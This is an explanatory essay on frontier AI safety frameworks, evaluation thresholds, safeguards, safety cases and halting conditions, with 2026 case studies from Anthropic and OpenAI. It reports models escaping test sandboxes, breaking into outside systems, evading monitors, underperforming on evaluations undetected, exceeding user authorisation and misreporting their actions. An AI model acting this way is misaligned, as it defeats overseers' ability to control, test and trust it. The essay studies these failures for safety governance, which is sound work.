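# Safety frameworks for frontier AI and national policies that put speed first

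## What is a frontier safety framework, and what makes a national policy speed-focused?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and at least eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. These companies acted voluntarily, though lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since started to require something similar. Over the same period, some governments began to prioritize speed. The clearest case is the United States, where since January 2025 the federal government has put the fast development and use of AI first and treated new restrictions mainly as obstacles.

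*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists many names for the same kind of policy, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework". Sixteen companies agreed on a meaning for "frontier" when they signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore leave the frontier because newer ones have overtaken it, without having become any safer.

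### From a named danger to a fixed response

Suppose a developer is training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The model could explain laboratory work to an untrained person or help them find out why an attempt failed. The same abilities are useful to students and drug researchers, so the developer has good reason to keep them.

The developer's first job is to describe the danger precisely enough to test for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the frameworks of the Forum's six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) use nearly the same threshold, which is whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that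 triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. Developers could instead use a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. That would be closer to what matters, but nobody can yet estimate those quantities reliably. They could also set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to what the model can do. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and have become the usual choice for biology.

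The companies agree less than they seem to. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools the public could use at the time. A fixed year keeps the standard constant as ordinary tools improve, but a moving baseline captures only what the newest model adds, so the total danger can grow through steps that each look small. Every company also qualifies the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must still use their own judgment about what those words mean.

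Developers gather evidence through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. For biology, they use written benchmark questions, red-teaming sessions in which biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do with the model than without it. The Forum advises developers to weigh the results together, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. Even if the results clearly show that a model gives dangerous help, an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials to make a weapon. The Forum therefore treats a crossed threshold as a reason for more assessment or more protection, not as a forecast of an attack.

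The protections that lower risk are called safeguards. Here they might include a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers, limits on who may use the model without the filter, and strong security around the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advises developers to reassess risk at that point, because the planned safeguards may turn out to be too weak. The Seoul signatories promised to continue with a model only if they judge that its residual risk would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. A halting condition is a circumstance in which a developer commits to stop.

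So the logic is conditional. If a model shows a certain ability, the developer must respond in a certain way. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted its original policy to handle risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge rapidly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* adds that a clear trigger keeps a developer from paying for safeguards too early or starting on them too late. Clear triggers also help outsiders, and the UK government asked for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them.

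*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) states the conditional most exactly. It pairs a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a dangerous task, with a "key control indicator", such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops. It links both to a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a developer or a society will accept. Any two of these determine the third. For example, if a model improves novices' results by a given amount, the developer's risk tolerance determines the minimum share of dangerous requests that the filter must stop. A developer that doesn't state a tolerance has still chosen one, because its safeguards imply it, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

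Practice has been messier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) record in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons, although no test had shown that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model.

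One response is to specify less in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a threshold for help to people with basic technical training, but the company now says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether the threshold has been met or which safeguards will be enough. It recommends instead that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is more honest about the state of the tests, but it loses some of the appeal of a conditional commitment because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

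### Four stages from older industries

Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators had dealt with rare disasters for decades before AI companies wrote their first frameworks. In 2005 Raz and Hillson reviewed risk management across many industries and found five common steps: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. Campos and colleagues rearrange these into four stages for AI. They move the choice of an acceptable level of risk from planning to analysis, and they fold monitoring into treatment. They also make governance a separate stage, arguing that AI has little regulation and that its risk management practices are still new. The separate governance stage follows the general AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

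Identifying a risk means finding out what could go wrong and how. Nuclear engineers draw event trees, which trace an initial mishap forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. An AI developer can map the case of the novice with a pathogen step by step in the same way, and can ask testers to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

Analysis compares the danger with a limit. In aviation the regulator sets that limit, and the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no comparable authority had set a figure for frontier AI, and they found no developer that had explicitly set its own.

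Treatment means choosing safeguards, applying them and checking that they work. Governance determines who decides, who can object and who checks. Campos and colleagues want a named person to own each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions, and an audit team independent enough to challenge them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that strong governance can keep competitive pressure from gradually weakening a company's safety practices.

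The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the industry's own list of what a framework should have. Its five components fit the four stages, and the Forum links each one to the numbered Seoul commitments.

| Stage | In the biological example | Forum's component | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Experts map how a novice could use the model to obtain, make and release a pathogen | Risk identification | I |
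| Analyse | The developer sets a threshold for help to novices and tests the model against it | Capability and risk thresholds; capability and risk assessment | I, II |
| Treat | The developer adds filters and protects the weights, and stops if the residual risk is too high | Risk mitigation | III, IV, V |
| Govern | Named people decide, others check them, and the company explains changes to the framework | Risk governance | VI, VII, VIII |

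The list is a preliminary consensus among the companies that would have to follow it, and its wording is firmer in some places than in others. A company whose safeguards fall short commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". On governance, frameworks "may" list commitments that ensure internal compliance, "to the extent feasible".

The older methods may not fully carry over to frontier AI. A reactor has one purpose, and engineers can use long records to estimate how often its parts fail. A frontier model has countless uses, there is no record of its worst failures, and many of the dangers come from people trying to cause harm, which aviation safety mostly does not have to assume. The Frontier Model Forum cites all of these differences to explain why estimates for AI remain largely qualitative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*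 (2026), which works from the international ISO standard for risk management, still describes the use of such methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 divides the subject by type of risk (endogenous, application and derivative) rather than by stage.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

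METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September of that year. On 27 October, just before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government took up the idea in *Emerging processes*, a list of nine safety processes for leading developers. The first process, "responsible capability scaling", included most of what later frameworks share: risk assessment before development and deployment, thresholds and safeguards chosen in advance, a check of residual risk, and preparations to pause. The government said it was not mandating any of these processes. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

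Only a few companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number had more than doubled during 2025.

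Those figures make adoption look slightly better than it is. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI. Of the twelve companies that had published one, METR found that nine set capability thresholds. The other three, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, described safeguards without tying them to such thresholds.

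### What makes a policy speed-focused

A national policy is speed-focused when it prioritizes building AI at scale and getting people to use it, is suspicious of rules that apply before release, and aims to keep the country ahead of its rivals. US federal policy since January 2025 meets all three criteria. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) is titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and the OECD (2026) describes it as a fundamental turn away from Biden-era risk management. An action plan followed in July 2025. It called for a "try-first" culture and faster adoption by private firms, and advised steering federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. TIME reports that President Trump promised at the launch "to do whatever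 it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

A policy is speed-focused only if it combines these features, because nearly every government wants growth from AI. The UK described its 2023 paper as part of a "pro-innovation approach", but also used it to suggest that companies prepare to pause. Speed-focused governments differ most from others in their attitude to conditions that must be met before release. That attitude conflicts with the idea of a framework, which consists largely of such conditions.

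A speed-focused policy can still contain safety measures. Alongside its headings on red tape and faster adoption, *America's AI Action Plan* has headings on investing in interpretability (the study of how models work inside), control and robustness, and on building an "evaluations ecosystem". Better tests would help any developer that has a threshold to apply. But a government can pay for tests without deciding what should happen when a model does badly on one, and making that decision is the purpose of a safety framework.

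Companies can also keep strict frameworks under a government that does not ask for them, but a single company may be unable to implement some safeguards alone. Anthropic gave this as a reason for loosening its policy in February 2026, along with the ambiguity of its tests and what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter on its own.

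## How should a framework decide that a model is dangerous?

A framework's safeguards and halting conditions take effect only after someone judges that a model is dangerous. That judgment depends on earlier choices about which harms to look for, how much risk to accept and what test result would show that the risk is too high. Mistakes in these choices are hard to catch later, since nobody tests for harms that weren't listed.

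### Finding the dangers and tracing how harm would happen

Frontier frameworks cover only a few of the things that can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that justify including a danger: the model adds to the danger instead of just replacing a search engine, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible (though not necessarily likely) path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. On severity, the Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

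The Forum's six members cover much the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including AI systems that automate AI research. Each company covers at least two of the three. Autonomous behaviour is the hardest to assess, because it has no historical precedents and there are no established methods for assessing it.

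A fixed list also leaves out dangers that its writers didn't foresee. Some developers look for new dangers by studying how people use their released models or by consulting experts from other fields, and a framework should require them to do this regularly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers somewhat behind the leaders, adds a precaution that takes little effort. It sets a score threshold on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and any model that exceeds the threshold must go through more intensive evaluation, even if it hasn't yet shown any particular dangerous ability.

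The next step is threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security for tracing how a particular attacker could use an AI model to cause a disaster. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where a model would help. They can also start with what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both. A good threat model identifies the attacker, what the attacker lacks and the step that the AI model makes easier, so the developer knows what to test. For example, if novices fail mainly because they are clumsy with laboratory equipment, a written quiz won't show whether the model helps them overcome that problem.

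### Setting a tolerance and working out the risk

A developer should set its risk tolerance before it sees any test results, or it may pick a limit that its model happens to meet. The Forum says the final decision on acceptable trade-offs requires public debate because it involves the whole society's values. Campos and colleagues found no developer's figure for risk tolerance, so only an invented example can show how one would be used.

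Suppose that people make two attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and that a new model without safeguards would raise that chance to 1.5%. The yearly risk would rise from about 1% (2 × 0.5%) to about 3% (2 × 1.5%), so the model would add about 2%. (The exact figure is 1.98%, because simple multiplication counts a year with two successful attacks twice.) If the developer tolerates an added risk of 0.01% a year, or one chance in 10,000, the model's added risk is 200 times the limit, and safeguards must remove 99.5% of it.

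All of these inputs are guesses, and a real developer would be unsure of every one. Changing them changes the answer as follows.

| Change to the invented example | Added risk a year | Multiple of the tolerance | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | 200 | 99.5% |
| One attempt every five years | 0.2% | 20 | 95% |
| The model raises success only to 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 | 95% |
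| Both of these together | 0.02% | 2 | 50% |
| The model raises success to 5.5% | about 10% | about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| The developer tolerates 0.1% a year | 2% | 20 | 95% |

Even a developer that has overestimated either the number of attempts or the model's help tenfold needs strong safeguards, because it must still remove 95% of the added risk. It could do without safeguards only if its estimate were 200 times too high. However, safeguards that may leave 5% of the risk are much easier to build than safeguards that may leave only 0.5%. Removing 99.5% of the risk is also not the same as blocking 99.5% of dangerous requests, because an attacker can try again. Someone who makes 200 independent tries against a filter that stops 99.5% of them has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

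The developer also has to say what its limit covers. If ten developers each add 0.01% a year, society bears about 0.1%.

Many people will object that the probability of an unprecedented event is guesswork. Because there are no past cases to count, developers often get their numbers by asking experts, as the Forum acknowledges. A guess stated as a figure such as 99.5% can look like a measurement. A developer that wants to release a model can also adjust its inputs until the estimate supports release.

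A framework that uses words instead of numbers also has to rely on a guess about how often people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, but it leaves the guess unstated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people make weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". According to the Forum, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Two managers might agree that a set of safeguards is sufficient while one imagines a remaining risk of one in a hundred and the other one in a million. Writing down numbers would reveal the disagreement. The sensible course is to publish ranges with reasons and plan for the higher-risk end. Where a range is too wide to settle whether to release a model, it can still show which input most needs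 research.

### Turning the tolerance into thresholds

Developers cannot recalculate the yearly risk of attack every time they change a model, so they need thresholds that are easier to check. In the invented example, suppose the developer's safeguards reliably remove 95% of any added risk. The developer can then accept an added risk of 0.2% a year before safeguards. With two attempts a year, the model may raise the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.6%. No practical experiment could detect such a small change directly, so the developer has to measure something else instead, such as how well novices do on a laboratory task, and argue that it tracks the danger.

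Computing power is the simplest stand-in for danger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a compute threshold catches every very large model, including one whose dangers nobody has thought of. Legislators have used such thresholds to decide which developers a law covers. But the thresholds miss small models with specialized training, so METR's template excludes any model with special training on chemical or biological data from its lighter procedure. They also miss improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts. And they become outdated as more efficient algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing power.

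Capability thresholds catch a dangerous ability however the developer produced it. They miss abilities that the framework doesn't list or that testers fail to bring out. They also ignore the setting, although a model behind strict access controls is less dangerous than one with the same score whose weights anyone can download. A threshold for estimated risk accounts for the setting, the safeguards and the likely number of attackers, but it is only as reliable as the estimate.

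These measures work best together. A capability threshold should trigger closer assessment, and a limit on residual risk should determine whether the developer may continue. METR's template uses computing power as a supporting measure that signals when to test again.

### Testing what a model could do

A model may be able to do much more than its test score suggests, so evaluators have to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Under METR's template, evaluators should find tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, then show that this model cannot do them even after serious effort. That effort should match what a malicious actor with the weights and code might attempt, including further training, better prompts and extra tools. Anthropic initially fell short of this standard, reporting in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques,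 such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities.

Users also go on finding better ways to use a model after its release, and the next model may be well into training before anyone tests again. The alarm should therefore go off some way below the level of real danger. METR's template has developers publish early-warning scores, below which they feel confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability, along with their best estimate of how a model that had the ability would score. It requires a new round of tests whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency.)

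Such margins are rough. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

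Testing just before public release is too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company's own staff may already rely on it for research. METR's template requires a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, before the developer scales up a leading model, and a third party must approve the case. A model that can automate AI research also needs a safety case before the company uses it internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training or internal deployment. Before training, a developer can only forecast what the finished model will do, so it still has to test during training and afterwards.

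Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than the recent Claude models before it, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and interpretability research, which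 depend less on how a model behaves in a staged test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biology evaluations ask a model questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with a model's help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

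The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). It also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

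The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not help novices enormously, but weak evidence that they did not help at all. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling, roughly the effect in the invented example, about one time in four.

The study's result is a poor guide to later models. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such errors. People are also likely to get better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The researchers did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and they did not study experts. They warn against using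 their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

In a companion study to the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, a reason to be wary of expert guesses about how much a model helps. But because the forecasters gave numbers, the trial could show how wrong they were, whereas almost any result would have fit a prediction of "meaningful" help.

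### Two decisions in November 2026

Anthropic announced its new model on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed CB-2, its higher biology threshold. The lower threshold, called CB-1 in the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, covers helping people with basic technical training with known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need for new weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy describes a well-funded team that could manage without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

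Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In one exercise, whose results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams used the model on scenarios that included work with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

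Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He objects that each new model does somewhat better than the last, the company decides that the scores are not yet high enough, and nobody outside knows what score would be. He expects that some model will eventually bring a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". METR's template offers a partial remedy. If Anthropic published the scores it would expect from a model with CB-2 abilities, outsiders could see how close each release came. Published scores would not catch a jump between rounds of tests, so the developer also needs a wide margin and tests during training.

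Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers the pace of progress as well as the ability of any one model. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

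In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, a day after the card's date, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is going.

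The observed pace was already close to the threshold. METR, which had access to unpublished company data, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. Mowshowitz thinks that Mythos 5.2 has crossed it. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that such a figure cannot rule out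 a doubling.

The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. METR's template requires protections unless a developer has reasonably strong evidence that a model is below the threshold by a safety margin. Under that rule, an interval of 1.62 to 2.28 would count as crossing a threshold of 2. Anthropic's policy instead depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling, which leaves doubtful cases to the company's judgment.

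Anthropic was still right to count expected progress. It says in its filing that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and that it has previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If it had to wait until it observed a doubling, it would act too late. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, on the grounds that confidential information could speed up other developers. Anthropic also does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

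## What should a framework require once a model is found dangerous?

No single protection covers every way a dangerous model can do harm. A user could trick it into helping with an attack, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could break into other people's computers while its developer is still training it. Filters on the public product protect only against the first of these.

OpenAI faced all of these dangers in the summer of 2026. AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

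### Matching the protection to the danger

Developers protect against misuse in layers, because every layer sometimes fails. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers: controlling who gets access, screening questions and answers as they are produced, checking conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99% if their failures were unrelated. But a jailbreak that gets past one filter may well get past a similar one, so developers have to keep attacking their own defences. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has met its goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them.

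None of these layers stops someone who has stolen the weights. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

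Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 security once models can replace the rare experts behind new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Its own current standard is lower. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard must stop, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unfiltered help through a jailbreak. That reasoning holds for novices seeking help with pathogens but is weaker for a model that a hostile state would want for itself. For automated research, Anthropic's recommendation does cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

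Restricted release limits how many people can try to misuse a model while the developer is still learning how they might do it. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Such limits also hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

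Restricting customers' access does not prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, barriers between that work and the internet, and monitoring of everything Astra does with tools. Previously, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is enough to matter to a company trying to move fast. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic made similar changes and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

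The developer also needs a plan for when these measures fail. Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 20 September a model in training, which was meant to be offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Fortune had described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's statement leaves it to staff. A framework should make the pause automatic, because an AI agent can do a great deal during such a delay. It should also require a person to justify restarting the activity rather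 than stopping it.

### A safety case for a model that can hack

A safety case is meant to show that safeguards are enough, which a list of them does not do. The developer states a conclusion, usually that the residual risk is acceptable, divides it into premises that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. Critics can then challenge the premises one at a time. If a necessary premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, however good the rest of the evidence is.

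In a safety case for a model with strong hacking ability, the developer might conclude that releasing the model with its safeguards adds no more risk of severe harm than the developer tolerates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supplies much of the evidence such a case would need, though OpenAI does not present it in this form.

| Premise | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| The public cannot get serious help with attacks | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters back up its refusals |
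| Approved users will not misuse its full abilities | Only a small group of testers had them at first |
| The model will not attack anyone on its own | It never went after bait targets in a simulated hacking test; Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests |
| If it did, monitors would catch it in time | Classifiers check its reasoning and actions, and stop suspicious activity |
| Nobody can steal the weights | OpenAI encrypts them and isolates the systems that hold them |

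The premise about the public is more plausible when a model has other defences behind its refusals, and when the developer can close the account of anyone it catches misusing the model and fix the gap they used. If refusals were the only defence and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success within eight tries.

The evidence on the model's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI's tests were reassuring, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, also in simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The case therefore has to rely on the monitors.

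That is its weakest premise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Still, a monitor that misses something gives no sign that it has failed, and if a model can underperform unnoticed, the test results behind the other premises are less reliable too. The September incident also suggests that a model may not be stopped quickly even when the alarm is raised promptly.

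OpenAI could strengthen the safety case by relying less on the model's written account of its own thinking. Strict limits on the model's tools and network access work whether or not that account is accurate, although they make the model less useful. Someone outside the company, such as an auditor or an embedded evaluator, should judge whether the revised case is good enough, since the people who wrote it usually want the model released.

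### Stopping a release and stopping development

A developer that withholds a model from release can still train it further, use it for research and store its weights. Withholding it is enough if the danger is misuse by customers, but if the danger is theft or escape, the developer also has to stop some of its internal work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches its "High" danger level to have adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", the higher level, the safeguards must also be adequate during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. This condition is weaker than it looks, because a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. The framework separately requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it would be clearer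 to make the halt last until the safeguards are working and have passed tests.

OpenAI has since stopped in both ways. It dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after tests found that the model went beyond what users had authorised and misreported its actions. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, a modified version was still likely to follow soon. This decision concerned a product, and the company could keep improving the model.

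The August pause affected only part of development. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September announced that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level. After the September incident, it stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

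A halting condition should specify which activities stop, because a total halt would not always be safer. Researchers often have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its more secure systems. A halting condition might forbid training that adds capabilities but allow tests in an isolated environment.

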